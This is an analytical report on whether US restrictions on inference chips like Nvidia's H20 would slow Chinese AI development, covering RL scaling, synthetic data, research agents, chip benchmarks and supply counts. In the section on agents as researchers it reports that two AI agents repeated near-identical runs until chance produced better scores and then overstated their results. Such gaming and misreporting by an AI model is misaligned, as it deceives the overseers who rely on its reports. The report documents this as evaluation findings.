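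Here C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The best recipe had a B of about 2. At that value, a lab that uses twice C_mid gets 80% of the possible gain, and halving its compute reduces that to 50%. A lab that uses eight times C_mid gets over 98%, and halving its compute still leaves it with 94%. A shortage of rollouts could therefore be much more serious for a lab in the middle of the curve than for one near the top.

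The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, leading to a higher final score. This is some of the better evidence that inference capacity matters for building models, since longer rollouts use more of it and a lab with little to spare might settle for the lower ceiling.

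Some of Khatri and colleagues' improvements saved compute instead of raising the model's performance ceiling. In their setup, some chips generate rollouts while others update the model. The generating chips would sit idle if they had to wait for each update, so Khatri and colleagues sent them new parameters while they were still generating. The model reached about the same ceiling with less compute. A Chinese lab could use the same method, which the paper describes in full.

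Ord takes a less favourable view of reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's o1 charts, using 100 times as much compute for it raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the test-time curve. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over roughly that range of compute. Halving the compute for reinforcement learning would then lower the score by about 4.5 points, which the lab could recover by letting the finished model reason about 1.4 times as long.

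Ord also argues that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better than its predecessor when it wrote the same number of tokens, but it could productively write about 30 times as many. On this view, a shortage of inference chips would hurt a lab mainly when it offered the model to customers.

Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but thinks the figure of 10,000 is based on little data. Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points on OpenAI's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the slope for their recipe was more than twice that for the method DeepSeek used, although those experiments used far less compute than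 OpenAI's runs. If better recipes have made the curve steeper, labs gain more from each rollout and so lose more when they have to run fewer.

Ord wrote in November 2025 that reinforcement learning would probably stop yielding large gains for little compute after one or two more large increases. A year later, progress on tasks with checkable answers was still rapid. METR, a non-profit evaluator, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found some capabilities still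 improving exponentially. Better pretraining and software may account for some of this progress, so it doesn't refute Ord's estimate of the slope.

Results on small models should be read with more caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Only one of the versions was clearly better across the tests.

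### How much depends on the base model

Reinforcement learning can reward a base model for solving a problem only if the model already solves it at least occasionally. A stronger base model occasionally solves more of the hard problems, so it can learn more from the same number of rollouts. This is the best experimental support for the view that training capacity matters more than inference.

DeepSeek applied similar reinforcement learning to two base models, and the model trained from the stronger base scored 24 points higher on AIME 2024. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 71.0% for the model trained from DeepSeek-V3 (an earlier figure than DeepSeek's 77.9%) and 47.0% for the one trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. V3 needs only slightly more arithmetic per token than the Qwen model because it uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but it needs far more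 memory.

Better methods can make up some of the difference. Another group applied a newer method, VAPO, to the same Qwen model and reached 60.4%, which closed more than half the gap. But a lab with the stronger base model could use VAPO too.

Khatri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their recipe to Llama 4 Scout, which is much larger than the model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its estimated performance ceiling was much higher. More rollouts would have improved the smaller model, but according to the fitted curve, it would never have reached the larger model's level.

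Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this training mostly makes models more likely to find solutions that the base model could already produce given enough attempts. The paper compares six training algorithms and finds the same limit with each. In some respects, the trained models could solve a narrower range of problems than their base models.

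*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned sequence. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which longer training led a small model to strategies its base model lacked. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some long tasks that no amount of test-time compute had made possible. The strict version of the limit therefore looks doubtful, but even the critics' examples start from a base model good enough to learn from its own attempts.

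Inference compute can also substitute for training compute, but inefficiently. Ord cites two estimates that a model needs about 1,000 times the inference compute to match 100 times the training compute. At that rate, a lab that trained its model with a tenth of a rival's compute would need about 30 times the rival's inference compute on every question. A lab could not do that for all its customers with any plausible supply of H20s.

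These results are evidence that inference chips alone could not produce a frontier model, which supports the opposing case. But they don't show that extra inference would be of little use to China. DeepSeek-V3 was a strong base model, and strong base models gain most from more rollouts. Training and inference compute seem to be more complements than substitutes, so extra compute of the scarcer kind is more useful. Experiments on single models can't determine which kind is scarcer in Chinese labs.

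### Writing training data

A model can also produce text for training other models. In one common method, a reasoning model attempts each problem several times, a program discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains another model to imitate the rest. DeepSeek did this while developing R1, and used 800,000 examples to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

Training on R1's examples produced very good results for the amount of compute. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's examples scored 55.5%, and another group then raised its score to 69.8% with reinforcement learning. The two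 methods can therefore build on each other, much as Somala described.

DeepSeek used only 5,000 of its 147,000 chip-hours to create the data. If that covers all 800,000 examples, each took about 22 seconds on one chip. The 512 chips that trained R1 could do the whole job in less than ten hours. A ban would have to cut a lab's inference compute very deeply to stop the lab from making a dataset of this size, although labs may now want much larger ones.

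The expensive part was developing R1, the model that the others learned from. A good teacher model can cheaply improve many smaller ones, but they usually remain less capable than the teacher. Synthetic data is therefore better for spreading a capability than for extending the frontier, unless the lab can pick out answers that are better than the model's usual ones. Epoch AI also warns that models trained heavily on another model's outputs tend to be brittle and to have benchmark scores that overstate their ability.

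A Chinese lab can train on answers from an American model instead of running a teacher model itself. The inference then runs on the American company's chips, so restricting chip sales doesn't prevent this training.

Models produce other kinds of training data too. To teach R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek needed pairs of answers labelled by which was better. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. This work is all inference, and labs need more of it as they train models for tasks where a program can't check the answer.

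### Using agents as researchers

Somala's argument that inference chips would supply research labour was mostly a forecast in early 2025, but by late 2026 there was evidence from actual use.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research but were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff thought none of the designs was useful, according to Newsroom America.

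Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the good results exaggerate what agents can do in real research. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal tasks are messier than METR's, so the figures aren't fully comparable, but messy tasks matter more to a research lab.

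The strongest evidence that agents speed up research comes from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR had unusual access to internal information. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from agents rather than, say, a larger supply of chips.

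*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of a harder kind of research. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a baseline method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Each agent had 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access.

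After Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time GPT-5.6 Sol's method took to run, the method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method made no real improvement. Both agents used some of the extra compute to repeat nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their write-ups overstated the results, and a person had to find out that the better scores were due to chance.

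Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still didn't match it, so carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concluded that compute was not the bottleneck for the automated researchers it studied. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found in two case studies that progress on tasks with easily checked results had not carried over to open-ended projects.

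Agents are already useful when people direct them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes agents writing code, repairing research software and running experiments while people set the priorities and judge the results. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes agents that spent a month, steered by people, developing software models of living cells. The agents used about $3,200 worth of tokens, at list price, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Their experiments used 2,020 chip-hours, worth about $4,040.

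The two costs were of the same order of magnitude, and the agents needed both kinds of compute. If a lab has plenty of chips for running agents but few for testing their ideas, the agents will have to wait to test them. This limits how far a lab could speed up its research with inference chips alone. But if METR is right about Anthropic, each inference chip has become much more valuable to a research lab since supporters of a ban first made their case, and its value should rise further as agents improve.

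### From a model's score to a country's pace

Most of these experiments varied compute by a factor of 30, 100 or even 10,000, whereas a ban on one class of chips might change a Chinese lab's supply by a factor of two. On Ord's figures, halving the compute for reinforcement learning lowers the AIME score by 4.5 points, and one of the test's 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. An effect of that size could matter to a lab but be hard to detect by comparing published scores.

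The experiments also kept nearly everything else the same. A lab that lost half its inference chips might serve fewer customers, choose problems more carefully or train for twice as long, rather than simply halve the number of rollouts. If it trained for longer, the finished model could be just as good but arrive later, and a curve of score against compute would show no loss. Researchers have not run an experiment that takes chips away from a working lab to see how it adapts.

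The published studies also don't include training curves for the current frontier models. Khatri and colleagues worked with much smaller models, and OpenAI's public training curves stop at o3. The tests favour subjects in which a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in mathematics and programming, which labs had singled out for reinforcement learning. Gains from more rollouts may be smaller in other kinds of work.

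Khatri and colleagues' use of compute may be a better guide to how a shortage would slow a lab. Their largest run took 100,000 chip-hours, but the whole study took more than 400,000. Most of the rest went on testing different settings and finding which ones would still work in a long run. A company might use a smaller share of its compute this way, since the study's purpose was to compare methods. Still, with a quarter of the compute, they could have done the largest run but would not have known which settings to use. Lin and Heim had this problem in mind when they compared training a model to a chemical experiment.

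## Measurements of which chips suit which part of the work

Generating rollouts and running research agents are both inference, but the best chip for inference depends on how many requests the chip handles at once and how long those requests are. An H20 can be slightly faster than an H100 at one kind of inference and several times slower at another. So the Institute for Progress's estimates that an H20 is 20% better than an H100 and equivalent to two of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs can only be right for some of the work.

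### Why memory limits decode and arithmetic limits the rest

A chip's speed on a job is limited by either its arithmetic units or its memory, depending on how many operations the job needs for each byte it reads. Suppose a chip can do 300 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte. If a job needs only 10 operations per byte, the arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time, and faster units wouldn't help.

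Decode needs about as many operations per byte as there are requests in the batch, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives. With 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes up two bytes. The chip reads it once per step and does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition, for every request in the batch. A batch of 20 requests therefore needs 40 operations for those two bytes, or 20 per byte.

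Prefill does the same arithmetic but reads the parameters once for all the tokens in a prompt. According to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), arithmetic becomes the limit once a prompt is longer than about 1,000 tokens. In tests on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, prompts of 4,000 tokens left about 97% of the memory bandwidth idle. Arithmetic also limits pretraining and the updates in reinforcement learning.

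According to the same paper, GDDR, the cheaper memory in graphics cards, is fast enough for prefill. A country short of HBM could therefore use GDDR for its prefill chips and save the HBM for decode.

### The H20 against the H100

The table gives each chip's speed with 8-bit numbers, which developers now often use for inference. The 16-bit speeds are about half as high. The last column shows how large a decode batch must be before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the limit. This batch size is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers because 8-bit parameters take half as long to read and 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast.

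| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillions a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Batch at which arithmetic becomes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 37 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 206 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | about 235 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 | about 310 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 125 |

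The H20's figures come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale. The other figures come from Nvidia's H100 datasheet and H200 page. Both list an 8-bit speed of 3,958, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, so the table halves that speed.

The 910C's arithmetic speed follows from efficiency figures in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and its memory figures are the commonly reported ones. Huawei announced the 950 figures in September 2025, and the finished products may differ. Huawei intended the 950PR mainly for prefill and the 950DT, due in late 2026, for decode and training. The 950DT would match the H20's memory bandwidth and have more than three times its arithmetic speed.

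The H200 is better than the H20 on every measure in the table. It has the same processor as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five, according to the Institute for Progress. The choice between the H20 and the H100 is less obvious, because the H100 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast but has slightly slower memory.

Take a model with 32 billion parameters in 16-bit form, which fills 64 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of it 62.5 times a second, and an H100 about 52 times. Each reading produces one token for every request in the batch, until arithmetic becomes the limit. If the requests are short enough to ignore their stored context, the highest possible outputs are:

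| Requests in the batch | H20 (tokens a second) | H100 (tokens a second) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 52 | H20 1.2 times as fast |
| 32 | 2,000 | 1,675 | H20 1.2 times as fast |
| 44 | 2,310 | 2,300 | level |
| 100 | 2,310 | 5,230 | H100 2.3 times as fast |
| 300 | 2,310 | 15,450 | H100 6.7 times as fast |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 simultaneous requests, and adding more makes each one slower. The H100's total output keeps rising until about 295 requests. A bigger or smaller model would change both chips' output, but they would still be equal at 44 requests.

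Real systems fall short of these ceilings. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) reports that a cluster of H20s reached 81% of its advertised memory bandwidth and 89% of its advertised 8-bit arithmetic speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that the H100 used only 27% of its bandwidth in an extreme case, when it served one request at a time with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The calculation is therefore a better guide to when each chip has the advantage than to its exact output.

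The claim that the H20 is 20% faster comes from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, before the chip went into mass production. The Institute for Progress repeated the claim in 2025. The number is very close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths (4.0 to 3.35, or 1.19). It is a fair estimate for decode when memory is the limit, but it is wrong for prefill and for decode with large batches of short requests.

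### What long reasoning changes

In a long reasoning trace, reading each request's stored record can take longer than reading the parameters, which the whole batch shares. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this lowers the number of operations per byte. The records can also fill the memory before the batch is large enough to keep the processor busy.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is a typical example. For each token, it stores two sets of 8 × 128 numbers in each of its 64 layers. At two bytes per number, this comes to about 0.26 megabytes per token, so a request with 16,000 tokens of context needs 4.2 gigabytes.

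A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for 167 such requests after loading the model's 64 gigabytes of parameters. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes and room for 137. When full, each server reads nearly all of its memory at every step, which takes about 24 milliseconds on either one, so the H20 server produces about 22% more tokens. The H20 server's arithmetic takes only about 12 milliseconds per step, so reading memory is still the limit even though the batch is far larger than 44. With very short contexts, a batch of 167 would run nearly four times as fast on the H100 server.

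So for models like this one, the 20% figure holds for long reasoning even in large batches. This supports the argument that the H20 suits reasoning models especially well.

But developers can also design models with smaller records. DeepSeek's attention method, which R1 uses, shrinks them by up to 93.3%, according to Zuo and colleagues. It also does more arithmetic for each byte it reads, which suits the H20 less well. When Zhang and colleagues introduced a faster 8-bit version of the attention arithmetic on their H20s, throughput rose by 16.9% with 56 requests per chip but hardly changed in small batches. This suggests that arithmetic limited throughput in large batches.

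A later DeepSeek design reads only selected parts of the record at each step. Liu calculates that this removes most of the reading, but the chip still has to store the whole record. How a company arranges its chips can make a bigger difference to inference capacity. In one common layout, every chip in a group of 16 H20s keeps a copy of every request's record, and the group has a calculated limit of about 70 requests of 8,000 tokens each. The limit rises to about 644 if each chip stores only the records of its own requests.

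### Measured speeds on H20 and Ascend systems

Several teams have published speeds for DeepSeek-R1, so the calculation can be checked against real systems. All results below are per chip, with about 4,000 tokens of context.

| Chip | Requests per chip | Time per output token | Output tokens a second | Input tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 32 | about 47 ms | 675 | about 2,060 |
| H800 | 128 | about 50 ms | 2,325 | 7,839 |
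| H100 | 128 | about 56 ms | 2,172 | 6,288 |
| Ascend 910C | 96 | 49 ms | 1,943 | 5,655 |

The H20 results are from Zhang and colleagues, and Zuo and colleagues collected the rest. The H800 test may have had nearly ideal conditions. DeepSeek reported an average of 1,850 output tokens a second per H800 in daily service. Throughput also depends on prompt length. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from a server of eight H100s with 2,000-token prompts, or about 2,790 per chip.

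The H20 produced less than a third as many output tokens as the H100, rather than being 20% faster. The teams used different software and different numbers of chips, but those differences alone can't explain such a large gap.

This is partly because R1 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, but different tokens need different ones. By Liu's formula, a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the model's experts, the blocks of parameters it chooses between. The chips therefore have to read most of the model while doing little arithmetic for each token. This raises the batch size at which the H20 and H100 perform equally from 44 tokens per step to about 800, shared among all the chips that run one copy of the model.

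Ant Group ran R1 on groups of 16 H20s. To save time, a small extra module predicted a token ahead and the main model checked the prediction in the same step, so each request took up two tokens per step. With 32 requests on each chip, a group processed 1,024 tokens per step, which is past the point where the H20 and H100 are level. The H100 should be ahead there, but only by about 1.3 times. Batch size probably explains most of the remaining gap. The H100 could serve 128 requests at nearly the same speed per user, and Zhang and colleagues found that the H20's arithmetic was too slow for batches that large.

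The limit on the H20 itself also moved from memory to arithmetic as requests per chip increased. Checking more guessed tokens adds arithmetic but little reading from memory. More guessing raised output from 43 to 52 tokens a second with one request per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests.

At the other extreme, the H20 does well when it serves a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running a newer DeepSeek model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight of these chips produced up to 271 tokens a second for one request. The highest reported speed on Nvidia's much newer B300 was 384 tokens a second, 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed in the number formats the systems used but only 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, so bandwidth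 evidently mattered much more than arithmetic speed here.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, but memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. At those rates, a chip released five years later would be about 11 times as fast at arithmetic but less than three times as fast at reading memory. The slower growth in memory bandwidth also supports Somala's argument that chips lose their value for inference slowly.

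Better software can improve performance as much as a new chip. In LMSYS's tests, it raised the output of the same H20s from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip, with each chip handling 32 requests of about 4,000 tokens. Storing parameters as 4-bit numbers is especially effective, because a chip can read them four times as fast as 16-bit ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares this speedup to the gain in bandwidth over two generations of Nvidia chips. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, but it can store parameters in 4 bits and calculate in 8.

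Very long contexts reduced the H20's throughput even with good software. With a million tokens of context, each H20 could serve only four requests at once and produced 177 tokens a second.

Huawei's chips performed much better in these measurements than earlier estimates suggested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek researchers estimated that a 910C is 60% as good as an H100. In the R1 tests, the 910C was about 90% as fast as the H100 at both prefill and decode, and it produced 2.9 times as many output tokens as the H20. When users needed replies at under 30 milliseconds per token, it was still 2.3 times as fast as the H20.

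Huawei's own engineers ran these tests with SiliconFlow, a Chinese inference company, so they had a strong incentive to tune the system carefully. They used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which links 384 chips through a very fast network, and spread the decode work for one copy of the model over 160 chips. A buyer with ordinary Ascend servers may not get the same speeds. The tests also used short contexts. The 910C slowed from 2,733 tokens a second to 1,943 when the combined prompt and output grew from about 2,000 to about 4,400 tokens, and a reasoning model may write many times more than that. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a 910C would do about 80% as much work as an H20.

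For these kinds of decode, a 910C is therefore worth between 0.8 and 2.9 H20s, depending mainly on request length, rather than half of one. In the earlier example of a lab replacing 40,000 of its lost H20s, the number of 910Cs needed would fall from 80,000 to between 14,000 and 50,000. Huawei would still have to make the chips, but their quality is a smaller obstacle than supporters of a ban assumed.

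### Rollouts on one chip, updates on another

The two stages of reinforcement learning suit different chips, because generating rollouts is mostly decode and updating the model depends on arithmetic. If the developer uses every rollout once, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic, but it takes a larger share of the time because it uses less of the processor's capacity.

Suppose updates use 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. Liu calculates that decode with a large DeepSeek model and a batch of 64 uses about 12% of an H20's peak, even when the software makes good use of the memory. Generation would then take about 53% of the time. On an H100, which has a much higher peak, the same work would use only about 1.5% of that peak, and generation would take about 90% of the time. A better batch that raised the H100 figure to 5% would reduce generation's share of the time to 73%. The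 true share varies with the model, the batch and the length of the rollouts, but generation can easily take most of the time.

Longer reasoning increases the share of time spent on generation. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that generation time grew faster than update time as answers got longer, because the stored records left room for fewer requests per chip. The researchers were from Peking University and StepFun, a Chinese developer of commercial AI models. They had first used the same chips for both stages in turn, then built StreamRL to separate the stages.

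StreamRL can put the two stages in different data centres. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues used 32 H20s to generate rollouts for a 7-billion-parameter model, and H800s in another data centre to update it. Each rollout went to the H800s as soon as it was finished, and after each update the new parameters went back to the H20s. The two sites needed only one dedicated link. Even for a 72-billion-parameter model, sending the new parameters took less than ten seconds, or under 2% of each training cycle. Pretraining across two sites is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

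For the same hardware cost, the mixed system did 1.23 to 1.31 times as much training as a system with only H800s. An H20 server cost about 35% as much as an H800 server. The experiment is good evidence that H20s are useful for building models as well as for serving customers, although it used a small model and measured savings in money rather than time.

If a lab can't buy more H800s, H20s could be worth far more to it than those savings. For example, a lab might have 100 H800s that spend 70% of their time generating rollouts and 30% updating the model. If H20s did all the generation, the H800s could update the model continuously and complete 3.3 times as many training cycles. This would take about 200 H20s if each generated 1.2 times as fast as an H800, or about 700 if each were only a third as fast, as in the R1 tests.

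To keep both groups of chips busy, the lab has to generate rollouts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the update runs. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model and found that the model learned about as well as with the ordinary method.

A lab with only H20s would be in a much weaker position. Replacing the 100 H800s with 100 H20s might make generation slightly faster, but the updates would take 6.7 times as long, and each cycle would take about 2.6 times as long. H20s are therefore most useful to a lab that already has some fast training chips, as the leading Chinese developers do.

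The lab could also generate its rollouts on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for updates, which would let it use domestic chips in model development even if they were hard to train on. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this, but their design only requires the generating chips to run the model and receive new parameters. The R1 measurements suggest that 910Cs would be fast enough, at least for short and medium-length rollouts.

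Zhong and colleagues found that generation time soon stopped falling as they added chips, because extra servers let the lab run more rollouts at once but don't make any single rollout finish sooner. At 50 milliseconds per token, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes about 27 minutes. In Huawei's tests, the 910C could cut this to about 8 minutes by serving only eight requests at once, but its total output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second.

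A few very long rollouts can hold up a whole training cycle while most of the chips sit nearly idle. StreamRL predicts which rollouts will be longest and runs them on separate servers in smaller batches. Together with its other scheduling changes, this made the training of a 72-billion-parameter model 1.48 times as fast on the same number of H800s. A speedup of that size could make up for losing about a third of a lab's chips.

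### Training on H20s

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large is the best-known possible example of pretraining on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) reports that Tencent, in notes published with the model in November 2024, said the model was trained on H20s.

They also examined Tencent's training code to see which chips it could have run on. The code relies on Nvidia's communication software, which rules out AMD's chips. It also uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100's generation, and a direct way of sharing memory that Nvidia limits to its data-centre products. The H20 meets these requirements, but so do the A100, the H100 and a few others, so the code is consistent with training on H20s but doesn't prove it.

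The case therefore rests mainly on Tencent's notes, which give instructions only for fine-tuning. Tencent's publications on other models mention A100s and H100s, so H20s were not its only option. It may have pretrained Hunyuan-Large partly or entirely on other chips.

Based on the chips' specifications, a lab pretraining a model would need about 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H800, assuming both chips work equally efficiently. At 35% of the H800's price each, those H20s would cost about 2.3 times as much in total. They would also need more space and more network connections, although their larger memory would help with models that are too big for one chip. A company that could buy H800s would have little reason to pretrain on H20s, but the 2023 rules ended legal sales of H800s to China.

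## Counts of the chips China can use

A ban on inference-optimised chips could delay China's models only if such chips are a significant part of its supply and Chinese developers can't replace them in time. Judging either condition requires a count of the chips China can use. Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a full one, so analysts estimate it from company accounts, customs records and court cases, with a fair amount of guesswork.

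Most counts of the chips China can use are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit arithmetic speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. An H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100, although it reads its memory 1.2 times as fast. For work whose speed depends entirely on reading memory, the unit therefore understates the H20's performance by a factor of about eight.

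The fullest count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), adds up every source of supply to reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. Both estimates are very uncertain, so the close match may be partly luck. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's numbers give for chips inside China.

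### Chips bought from Nvidia

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or about $12,000 a chip. This is one of the more reliable numbers in the count because Nvidia has to publish its revenue. But Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, so its accounts don't show when anyone switched the chips on.

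The Institute for Progress estimated the stock at about a million chips in April 2025, with 1.3 million more on order. If both figures were right, about half a million of the ordered chips arrived in time and 800,000 never did. If the institute undercounted the stock, as many as 1.3 million may never have arrived. Sales did not resume after Washington allowed them again in July 2025, because Beijing restricted imports, so the stock has stayed at about 1.5 million.

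The H200 might have taken the H20's place. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029.

Actual deliveries were tiny by comparison. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by early March, according to the Institute for Progress, and then reportedly paused production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China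 in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on the number of H200s sold to Chinese customers. In August, Colette Kress, then the finance chief, said that these sales had made up less than 1% of the quarter's data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89 billion, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), so the sales were below $890 million. Sales in the next quarter came to $2.4 billion before shipments stopped. Assuming a price of about $30,000 per H200, the two quarters together come to at most 110,000 chips. This is less than 4% of the number in McGuire's scenario, and about an eighth of the 890,000 that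 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought the January rule would allow.

Chinese companies also own about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s acquired before the rules covered them, plus a few tens of thousands of AMD chips.

### Chips made in China

Estimates of Huawei's output have been rising. McGuire collected forecasts of 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips for 2025, used the highest as the median case, and doubled it to 800,000 for a deliberately aggressive case. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had made about 800,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million for 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans and falls between McGuire's median case of one million and aggressive case of two million.

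Even so, Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. In McGuire's aggressive case, its output was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it started below 3% and fell to 1%. Epoch AI puts the 2026 figure at just under 4%, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, and at 6% if every uncertainty is resolved in Huawei's favour. So the two studies agree on the ratio, although McGuire underestimated the number of chips.

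The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* sounds much more optimistic, but it concerns market share. Domestic companies could easily have 90% of sales in a market that imports very little, even if their customers still wanted several times as many chips.

The effect of a ban on H20s depends less on how Huawei compares with Nvidia than on whether Huawei could make more chips if Chinese developers lost access to American ones. An AI chip needs one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of memory beside them. China has difficulty making both the dies and the memory.

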